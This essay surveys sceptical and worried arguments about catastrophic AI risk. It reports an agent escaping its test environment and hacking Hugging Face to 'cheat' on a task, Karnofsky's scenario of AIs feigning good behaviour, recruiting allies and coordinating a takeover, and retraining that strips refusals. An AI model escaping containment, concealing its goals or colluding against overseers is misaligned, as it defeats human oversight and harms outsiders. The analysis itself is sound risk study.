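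It isn't obvious that LLMs lack world models. In 2022 researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a more recent experiment, which Transformer also describes, networks learned to give almost perfect directions around New York City, but their internal map was full of nonsensical routes. So a network can acquire some model of the world by predicting sequences, though that model may be poor even when the predictions are good.

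Teenagers learn to drive with far less practice than driverless systems get. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, which is about 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's driverless system has covered more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions more in simulation. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because a teenager starts with about sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. Slow learning also matters less for software, since Waymo can train a system once and copy it to every car.

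LeCun's concession that LLMs can do coding and mathematics may matter more to the question of danger than his doubts about what they understand. AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics, so an LLM that could not clear a table might still help to invent a system that could. If so, a real gap in what LLMs understand would not stop them from contributing to recursive self-improvement.

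### Learning from experience

Supporters of scaling often quote Richard Sutton, who worked out much of the mathematics of reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto. His "Bitter Lesson" is that general methods with a lot of computing power usually beat attempts to build in human ways of thinking. But Sutton also suspects that intelligence comes from trial and error, a hunch that his former student David Silver picked up from him, according to Transformer.

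On this view, LLMs start in the wrong place. Pretraining penalises a network for departing from what somebody wrote. The network has no goal of its own at that stage, takes no actions and never finds out what an action would have led to. Compare temporal difference learning, a method that Sutton and Barto described in the 1980s and that also seems to drive the brain's dopamine system:

$$V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\,\big[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,\big]$$

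$V(s)$ is the system's estimate of how much reward will follow from its current situation $s$. After acting, it receives a reward $r$ and enters a new situation $s'$. If the outcome is better than estimated, the quantity in brackets is positive and the estimate goes up. The number $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Similarly, a driver who meets a traffic jam revises her estimated arrival time at once, without waiting until she gets home. Nobody has to supply the right answer, because the system compares its estimate with what happened.

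Developers also freeze an LLM's weights before release. A new employee who makes an expensive mistake on Monday will probably avoid it on Tuesday. An LLM can use notes about its mistake if someone includes them in its input, but its weights stay the same.

This objection was stronger when developers used reinforcement learning mainly to make models agreeable. They now also use it on tasks with checkable answers, and Transformer credits this kind of trial and error with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. Part of the objection still stands, because most of a model's knowledge still comes from human text and the method works best where there is a clear right answer, whereas animals manage even when it is hard to tell which action deserved the reward. How much this matters is a question of degree, and developers have been moving in Sutton's direction.

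Silver led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until 2026 and worked on AlphaZero, which beat Stockfish without studying any human games. In April he raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence that learns from experience and play, without human data. The method may not transfer, because most of life lacks the exact rules and undisputed winner of chess. Even so, Silver's scepticism about LLMs is not reassuring, since he is trying to build superintelligence another way.

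### A return to research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on AlexNet, makes a more modest claim. He calls 2012 to 2020 the age of research and 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling. Because developers have already scaled so far, he thinks "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

This claim is about where the next improvements will come from, and it sets no limit on what LLMs can do. It is also hard to test, because developers kept adding both computing power and new ideas after he made the remark, so the results can be credited to either. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

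People who run the largest laboratories are not certain either. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that existing techniques, with some innovation, might scale up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. He put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer to study new network designs. He helped invent the transformer, the design behind LLMs.

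### How long would a new method take?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that even if LeCun is right and LLMs never reach human-level intelligence, this would be no reason to assume the danger is far off.

He starts from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Transformers were nine years old when he wrote, so a middling guess is that the next advance of that size is nine years away. Deep learning, meaning the training of networks with many layers, is a bigger advance that he dates to 2010, which gives sixteen years. But a middling guess hides how soon the advance could come. In a simple version of the rule, if the last advance was $t$ years ago, the chance of another within the next $s$ years is

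$$P(s)=\frac{s}{s+t}$$

With $t=9$ this reaches 25% after three years, and with $t=16$ after a little over five. These match Alexander's figures, and he points out that people who believe in LLMs expect to wait about three to five years anyway.

The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as big as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as big as deep learning. It also assumes that the next big advance will be the one human-level AI needs. If the chance of that were only one in three, the 25% chance of an early breakthrough would fall to about 8%. The calculation is enough to support Alexander's point that needing a new method doesn't mean we have decades, but it doesn't show that a breakthrough is near.

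Alexander thinks the rule probably overestimates the wait, because AI now has far more researchers and AI systems will increasingly help them. He also expects a new method to mature quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the big computers now exist.

A new method needs data as well as computers, though. A world model needs video of ordinary life, ideally filmed from a person's own viewpoint, which is much scarcer than text. Transformer reports that start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. The head of one such company, Odyssey, calls today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which puts them well behind LLMs. Collecting the data could take years even if a laboratory had all the computing power it wanted.

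Finally, Alexander argues that laboratories have no reason to gamble on another method while LLMs keep improving. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the proposals they already have, after which scaling will resume where it left off. The few months are a guess, but LeCun's and Silver's companies, with over a billion dollars each, suggest that the search would not begin from nothing.

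#### Would the new method be safer?

AI that replaces LLMs could still be built with current methods in the broad sense. Alexander says LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still come from deep learning, and JEPA is a large neural network. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning would therefore apply to a superintelligence built that way.

LeCun answers this in a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*. He says the systems he wants would be controllable and safe by design, whereas developers try to make LLMs safe by fine-tuning (further training). In the planning formula above, the designers write the cost $C$ themselves, so they would not have to hope that training had produced the right goal. That would remove one of MIRI's main complaints.

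LeCun could be right that LLMs are limited but wrong that his alternative is safe, because it would leave another problem in place. A system that searches for the actions that best achieve an explicit objective is close to the utility maximiser that Grace thought ordinary AI systems need not resemble. Its designers would have to write an objective that was still acceptable when a very capable planner pursued it in ways they had not considered. They would also have to trust that the network's abstract states represented what they thought those states did.

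#### Newport's smaller danger

Newport is less optimistic than LeCun about any route to superintelligence. In September 2026 he wrote that we are "many, many key technical innovations" away from it, if it is possible at all, and that scaling LLMs alone will not be nearly enough. If several separate breakthroughs are necessary, Alexander's calculation for a single one is much too optimistic about speed. But Newport doesn't say which innovations are missing, so his estimate is difficult to check against laboratories' progress.

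Newport's near-term fear is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". He has in mind incidents like the summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which he blames on reckless experiments. He says millions of software developers use similar agents every day with few problems, so he thinks laboratories could avoid the harm by following ordinary safety procedures.

The prediction of cyber harm is based on what AI systems can already do, so it is much easier to defend than a prediction about superintelligence. The word "more" needs a separate defence. Doubts about superintelligence give no reason to think that less capable systems cannot cause a catastrophe.

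### AI as a normal technology

The second kind of scepticism does not depend on a technical barrier. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so they accept that it could transform society. They object to treating AI as a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They wrote the essay to describe present AI, predict the foreseeable future and advise on how to treat the technology.

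The essay predicts that AI's economic and social effects will unfold slowly, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Narayanan illustrates these stages with software in his slides on the essay. First, someone invents a method, such as the LLM. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users try the product by making simple apps. Eventually, people may adapt to it so fully that everyone has highly personalised software. Each stage requires people to change what they do, and faster progress in the laboratory won't necessarily make them change sooner.

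Narayanan and Kapoor think that benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, measure progress in methods well but economic effect poorly. For example, passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because much of that work is unlike the exam.

Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and some users were disappointed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, they wrote that readers persuaded by this disappointment might have misunderstood the thesis. They asked how good the evidence for someone's view of where AI is going could have been if one product launch could change it.

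By the same reasoning, a very impressive model is not much evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. This is fair, but it means that evidence that could prove them wrong has to come from elsewhere, such as how fast organisations hand over important work and how well they control the systems that do it. In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that opposed worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Barnett and colleagues complained that nothing could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view, and anyone who adopts the normal-technology view should avoid earning the same complaint.

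Even if the prediction is right, it may not be enough to dismiss the risk of catastrophe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, describes the essay's scenario as what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome. Someone could accept that the median future is slow and manageable and still think there is a 10% chance of disaster, much as homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

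#### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "superintelligence" confuses capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, with power, which is how much it can change in the world. A chess program has superhuman capability but almost no power, while an official of ordinary ability can have a lot of power by controlling an army. They argue that people became powerful mainly by using tools and can use AI in the same way. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they predict that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will be a growing part of people's jobs.

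*AI as Normal Technology* proposes controlling AI with methods that engineers already use on systems they don't fully trust, rather than relying on giving it perfect goals. Companies can audit and monitor an AI system, install circuit breakers that stop it automatically, and limit its access to what its task requires (the principle of least privilege). If these methods work, a system with somewhat wrong goals may be only a nuisance.

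The distinction between capability and power is a good one, and arguments for doom sometimes overlook it. But people can hand power to capable systems. An agent that can read a company's files, send its emails and spend its money is more useful than one that can't, so companies have a reason to grant that access. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, points out that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over most of the decision-making of someone like Tim Cook, the longtime head of Apple. If so, a person would keep the authority while a machine made most of the choices. It's not clear how much control that person would have, especially if stopping to check the machine's choices meant falling behind competitors.

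A system can also gain power that nobody meant to give it, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun has "zero concerns" about such incidents. He calls them totally preventable, because the agents were doing what their developers had asked and the sandboxes, the closed computing environments meant to contain them, were leaky. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the engineering, since better containment would have stopped the agents. But the incident counts against their prediction about control, because OpenAI had money, expertise and a strong reason to avoid the embarrassment, and still did not contain the agents.

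Controls that hold today's agents might also fail against much more capable ones. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. Defenders can use this ability to repair their systems, but an escaping AI could use it to get past security controls. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly organisations install repairs, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves emphasise that institutions move slowly. Slow diffusion is reassuring when it delays dangerous technology, but it can also delay defences.

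Their policy advice follows from their view of risk. They prefer resilience (making society better able to absorb attacks and accidents) to restricting who can build AI, because restriction concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Resilience makes sense for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but someone who takes extinction seriously will also want prevention, because recovery from extinction is impossible.

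### Pinker on intelligence and doom

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, argued at length with Alexander about AI in the autumn of 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) accepts that AI has real dangers but calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the one in which an AI uses our bodies as raw material for paperclips.

Pinker's main objection, which Alexander (2026) quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, is that writers on AI doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever people to an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only by observation and experiment.

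Alexander replies that his argument doesn't depend on such a strong claim. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a successor will surpass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below the human level. On whether intelligence is a single quantity, he notes that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. He adds that, across generations of AI, the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in those skills.

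AI provides good evidence for a general factor among skills that involve language, but weaker evidence for one that includes driving or clearing a table, where LeCun says LLMs are useless. Pinker's mechanism could be excellent at a thousand things and still have gaps. But a system could be dangerous without being good at everything, as human dictators are.

Pinker's point about experiments is stronger. However long a system thinks, it can't know the result of a drug trial that nobody has run. The need for experiments is a reason to expect delays, especially in biology and manufacturing, and to doubt stories in which a new superintelligence remakes the world in a weekend. It doesn't limit what such a system could eventually learn.

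In November Pinker returned to the subject in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped to write. In one of the scenario's endings, a superintelligence seems to share our values and brings cures for most diseases, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker also notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire on the dispute, Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points".

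Nobody can calculate these probabilities from past extinctions. The numbers are judgements, and two sensible people can differ by a factor of ten. But "preposterous" is also a judgement about probability, and without a figure it's harder to say what evidence would change it. Showing that one detailed story is unlikely isn't enough either, because almost any specific account of the next ten years is unlikely, including those in which everything goes well.

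The two men disagree less in practice than the tone of their exchange suggests. Robbins observes that both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and that neither wants to ban it.

### Which sceptical predictions have failed?

Some doubts about AI's abilities have proved wrong. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that score in July 2025. Williams contrasts this forecast with a scenario for the years up to 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote in 2021. Much of that scenario came true.

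Pinker's record on this is poor too. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not reliably count the trophies on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. The research organisation METR has since found that the length of software task AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially.

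Another doubt is whether LLMs can produce new ideas. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer in 2026 that an LLM is like a net whose mesh gets finer with more data but always has some holes. He thinks LLMs can only recombine what they have stored, and that genuine invention will require joining them to a system that manipulates explicit concepts.

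Two later results in mathematics are awkward for his claim. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove since 1859. Most human proofs recombine existing ideas, so if these proofs are said to do only that, the claim no longer rules out much that we care about.

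These failures do not refute every sceptic. They are concentrated in mathematics and computing, where a program can often check the answer. LeCun says LLMs excel in these fields, and Sutton's kind of trial and error is easiest to arrange there. LeCun's examples from the physical world still stand, since no car can drive itself everywhere and no robot can walk into an unfamiliar house and do the chores. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion covers decades, so a few months of mathematical results cannot settle it. Correctly predicting that AI would become more capable also does not show that someone can predict how it will affect us.

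### Speed, scale and direction

Williams, a philosopher and self-described sceptic, breaks the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims: that recursive self-improvement will begin within a few years, that it will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world almost at once, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade.

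Each part combines a direction with a speed and a scale. A sceptic can say that AI will speed up research but not explosively, that it will surpass us at many things and lag at others, or that society will take decades to absorb the results. Williams has some sympathy with all of this. He also thinks we should start by doubting any prediction of the largest and fastest change in history, because such predictions are rarely right. But he knows of no decisive argument against the belief, and he says the strongest arguments don't dispute the direction. Responsible sceptics should therefore accept that their opponents might be right, and governments should take that possibility seriously.

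This fairly describes Narayanan and Kapoor's view of economic change and much of what Pinker says about experiments. It fits Newport less well, because he doubts that we are heading towards superintelligence at all. LeCun accepts that AI will advance beyond today's systems but disagrees about which methods will get it there.

Agreement about direction may matter less than Williams suggests, though. Someone who predicts that the sea will rise by 100 metres next year is right about the direction, but that prediction is no reason to evacuate Paris. Speed and scale are a large part of the dispute over the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, since Collier's case against near-certain extinction depends on there being no sudden leap.

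However, slower progress makes little difference to dangers that don't depend on superintelligence. A group that wants to make a biological weapon, for instance, needs an AI that is good enough at biology, but the AI doesn't have to be better than every human at everything else.

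## The view that AI can cause catastrophe without superintelligence

Many people think the case for danger doesn't depend on superintelligence. They worry about AI that is good enough at one dangerous skill or that controls enough important systems.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish human extinction from two other permanent outcomes: a collapse of civilisation that nobody can reverse, and a lasting loss of people's influence over the future, which could happen to a population that was healthy and rich. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they separate an AI system's power from its intelligence, and they list what else its power depends on:

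$$\mathcal{P}=F(c,a,r,d,k;\eta)$$

Here $c$ is the system's abilities, $a$ its autonomy, $r$ the resources it can use, $d$ the authority people have delegated to it, $k$ its links to other systems, and $\eta$ the surrounding institutions and controls. Nobody knows $F$, so nobody can calculate with it, but the list is a useful guide to what to look for.

Sienicki and Sienicki don't conclude that present systems could end civilisation. To show that, someone would have to describe a believable route to a permanent outcome and explain why safeguards and recovery would both fail. Writers have proposed at least four routes. Large numbers of human-level systems could act together against people, people could use AI for mass harm, societies could gradually hand over economic and political power to AI, or smaller harms could accumulate until institutions failed.

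### Very many human-level systems

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. He leaves aside why they might turn on people and asks who would win if they did. He assumes only that AI can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, whereas earlier writers had usually given it extraordinary powers, such as inventing weapons that no army could resist. He compares the threat to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

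The population would be huge because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. When training ends, the owner can use the same computers to run copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes $10^{30}$ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that each copy then needs $10^{14}$ a second:

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}}=10^{16}\ \text{seconds}\approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

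This is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber Google's staff by more than 1,000 to one and amount to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Karnofsky based both figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power AI will need partly by comparing computers with brains. His figure for the computing power needed to run an AI is a tenth of the report's central estimate, which makes the population ten times larger. He says that using the central estimates throughout would make it larger still, but would also mean that the first human-level AI arrives later.

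K2, whose makers published its training records, offers a check. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running it takes about two. K2's largest model has 379 billion weights and learned from 17 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. Suppose each copy produces 100 tokens a second.

| | Karnofsky's assumption | K2's largest model |
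|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | $10^{30}$ | at most $4\times10^{25}$ |
| Operations per second to run a copy | $10^{14}$ | at most $8\times10^{13}$ |
| Copies that could run for a year | about 300 million | about 16,000 |

The running cost was a good guess. The training figure is at least 25,000 times K2's, and nearly all the difference between the two populations comes from it. Using a bigger network wouldn't close the gap, because it costs more to run as well as to train. If $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training tokens and $r$ the number of tokens each copy produces per second, the total running time is

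$$\frac{6ND}{2Nr}=\frac{3D}{r}$$

and $N$ drops out. At 100 tokens a second, 300 million copies would require about 20,000 times as many training tokens as K2 had. Reinforcement learning can generate new training data, so this isn't impossible, but nobody can read the 300 million off a model like K2.

What counts as one copy is also fairly arbitrary. A hundred tokens a second is roughly 25 times as fast as people talk. If each copy ran at talking speed, there would be 400,000 copies instead of 16,000, but they would do no more work in total.

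Karnofsky's conclusion could still hold if the AI copies were far fewer at the start. He expects them to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so that their numbers soon reach billions. But if they start with only as many copies as a large company has workers, most of their eventual numbers would have to come from this growth. That would take time, and people might notice signs of it, such as electricity bills and orders for computer chips.

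#### Could people resist human-level systems?

Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off the computers would make things harder for the AIs, but he doesn't find it very comforting. He expects the AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, as rebels usually do before a revolution. Meanwhile they could recruit human allies to rent servers and property for them, or appear to be working for a company while using its computers for their own purposes. If people ran only a few human-level AIs as a precaution, one that escaped would find plenty of computers to copy itself onto and few rivals competing for them.

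A forum post, *How dangerous is human-level AI?*, asks why no human has ever taken over the world. Some of the reasons might not apply to an AI. Most people don't want to rule the world, and the people who want to still get tired, grow old or die in accidents. Other reasons would apply equally to an AI. Competitors seize most opportunities before any one person can collect enough of them, and people who become too powerful provoke others to combine against them. A human-level AI would also depend on people to keep the power on and replace broken hard drives, so it would soon stop running if it killed everyone. Deleting an AI's files is also easier than killing a person, at least until the AI has copied itself.

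One reader of the post suggested that an AI attempting conquest faces perhaps a thousand obstacles, each with a 1% chance of stopping it. Its chance of getting past them all is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. The reader added that if someone built a thousand such AIs, maybe one would succeed. On these numbers, the chance of at least one success is about 4%, and with 300 million AIs it would be close to certain.

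However, this assumes that people learn nothing from the failures. After a few dozen failed attempts to conquer the world, governments would probably stop letting AIs rent servers. Karnofsky's AIs avoid giving this warning by waiting and rising up together, but that gives them only one attempt instead of millions.

The AIs would also have to cooperate. Karnofsky argues that rival AIs won't keep one another in check if they share goals that people don't and are willing to coordinate. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily than people do, since they all have the same weights. But if 300 million AIs were plotting together, any one of them that preferred its owner's side could report the plot. Karnofsky postpones the separate question of how often training produces the goals that such a plot requires.

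#### The attack on Hugging Face

Part of this story happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could perform cybersecurity tasks. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that an agent pursued the test so aggressively that it escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, denied that the agent had gone rogue. He said it had a task to do and its solution was "to cheat, basically".

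Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, reached real systems during security tests that summer, and most of the intrusions used basic methods (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

These incidents show that AI well short of superintelligence can escape a test environment and harm outsiders even when no human or AI intends harm. Karnofsky's story about a single escaped AI begins with such an escape. The AI must then copy itself, make money, win human allies and stay hidden for a long time, most of which would not help an agent that is only trying to raise its test score. The attack is therefore good evidence that developers can fail to contain their systems, but weak evidence that human-level systems would try to take over or could succeed.

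### People using AI for mass harm

Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute thinks that people pay too much attention to whether AI will go rogue. He argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the basic danger is the power that AI confers, whoever directs it. A machine with its own goals could use that power, and so could an army or a cult. He considers it a mistake to dismiss the whole danger because rogue AI seems implausible, as many people do.

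He starts from the fact that deep knowledge can be used for good or ill. Quantum mechanics helped to produce modern materials, much of molecular biology, and nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had only the benefits. An AI that is very good at discovering how the world works will likewise find dangerous facts alongside useful ones.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen doubts that this will last, because armies and some idealists who object to censorship will want models without such limits. Removing the limits can also be cheap. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. This weakness is particular to current methods, in which developers put refusals into a model by adjusting its weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust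 them again.

Some people would misuse such a model if they could. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted to bring about the apocalypse. By the mid-1990s the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists. A historian whom Nielsen quotes says police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Nielsen fears that AI could "greatly increase the supply of apocalyptic competence".

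The gap between four million and dozens can support either side. It suggests that the cult lacked competence, which AI might supply. But the cult already had scientists, money and the poison, and it still failed to kill on the scale it wanted. Advice from an AI would have helped with only some of its difficulties.

#### Does this argument need superintelligence?

Nielsen assumes throughout his talk that someone has built superintelligence, but he agrees with an imagined sceptic who says his real worry is human ingenuity turned to destruction. For him, the question is whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one. Bostrom calls the idea that such technologies exist the vulnerable world hypothesis, and its truth doesn't depend on whether computers exist. AI matters because it could find a recipe sooner or help more people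 to follow it.

How capable the AI has to be depends on what would-be attackers lack. A model as good as a competent specialist might be enough if they lack expert advice, but even a superintelligence's advice might not help much if they lack materials. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, thought a bomb could be alarmingly simple to make, and his remarks led at least two people to work out designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built a bomb from such a design, perhaps because the nuclear material is so hard to get.

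Even a modest amount of help could matter if many groups received it. Suppose that each of $n$ groups has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that the groups act independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, ten groups give a risk of 0.1% a year, and 1,000 groups give about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Nielsen worries about lower barriers even though hardly anyone wants to end the world. Controls on laboratory equipment can lower the risk by reducing $p$, and keeping dangerous models out of circulation can lower it by reducing $n$.

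Nielsen thinks that much of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, speeds up dangerous progress without making the world less vulnerable. If the user is a mass murderer, an AI that does exactly what the user wants is worse than a clumsy one. Nielsen may undervalue models that reliably refuse such users, since a refusal that was hard to remove would be a real barrier. But nobody has shown how to make refusals last in models whose weights are openly released.

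#### What the cyberattacks of 2026 show

Computer crime provides the best record so far of how people use AI that is good at something harmful. In September the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its allies were expecting trouble, but Martin noted then that attacks had not yet risen to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes. Two months later, attacks had started to do so. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap AI models, which made them faster and more persistent.

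The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. So the rise supports Nielsen's claim that AI makes harm easier to cause, but not the stronger claim that AI has already given ordinary criminals powers they could not have had before. Criminals' aims have not changed either. A thief who demands a ransom needs a victim who can pay, and the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want.

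Attacks on essential services are closer to the kind of harm that could kill many people. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC predicted that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. By December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC was warning that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Its reassuring remarks in November concerned the tools criminals were using that autumn, and those tools will improve.

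The other large scare of the autumn involved PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. In October, PHP's maintainers rushed out fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that OpenAI said advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did. However, InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the fixes were released.

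Accounts of the damage differ. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes real but limited attacks in October. In early November, the headline of Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the exploit as ravaging servers. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

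The PHP flaws show how much of the world can depend on one piece of software, and how suddenly AI can turn an old mistake into an emergency. They don't show that such an emergency would kill people. Even if millions of websites had gone down or come under criminal control, people could have recovered from the disaster.

#### Defenders have AI too

AI that finds software flaws for attackers can also find them for developers. In October, defenders had a head start and used it. A technology that helps both sides equally does not necessarily increase the danger.

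But AI can speed up the search for flaws without speeding up the other work of defending against them. According to Ferreira, PHP's small team of maintainers had known about one of the problems for two years. InfoQ reports that on the day of the repairs, some operators were still working out whether they used PHP. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers repaired seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left over from an incomplete repair in October.

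Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, gives a more general reason to expect attackers to gain more than defenders for now. As Martin reports, Chismon points out that an attack either works or fails, so an automated system gets clear feedback at once. Defenders often lack such feedback. An attacker also loses little when an attack fails, whereas a defender works on systems that people are using. A bad repair can cause the breakdown it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each defensive action.

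This fits what is known about current methods. Reinforcement learning should be better at teaching attack than defence, because a program can check whether a break-in worked much more easily than whether a company was kept safe for a year. If that is right, current methods could favour attack in computer security even if nobody intends it. The advantage may not last, since the NCSC is building its own automated defences, but Chismon says they aren't ready to be relied on.

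Biological attacks could be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, because an operator can repair a server overnight, but nobody can immunize eight billion people that quickly. On the other hand, biological attackers need equipment and materials, which governments can control. The events of 2026 provide little evidence about which of these differences matters more.

### A gradual handover of power

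People could lose control without anyone attacking them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, the people in charge have less reason to care what everyone else wants, and ordinary people lose much of their power to press their demands. States funded by oil are a rough analogy, because a ruler who doesn't need taxes can more easily ignore the public.

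The losses can reinforce one another. A company that earns its money with AI can spend some of it lobbying for weaker laws, which then make it easier to replace more people with AI. Every step could be legal and even popular.

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, which gives one writer's views rather than the whole institute's, describes how the handover might begin. Safety researchers used to argue about how strictly companies would isolate powerful AI, and some imagined a machine connected to the world only by a text channel. Companies instead connected their models to the internet and to every tool they could, because this made money. In 2016 Google used AI to cut its server-cooling energy by 40%. After a while, everyone comes to expect such a gain.

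The essay describes two investment firms with equally good AI. One employs a team to understand every trade the AI recommends before making it, while the other follows the recommendations without checking them. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day and will earn much more. Careful firms can then either do the same or shrink. This argument depends on the AI being reliable. If it made an expensive mistake once a month, it could ruin the firm that didn't check, and paying a team to review trades would be worthwhile.

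#### Could people take the power back?

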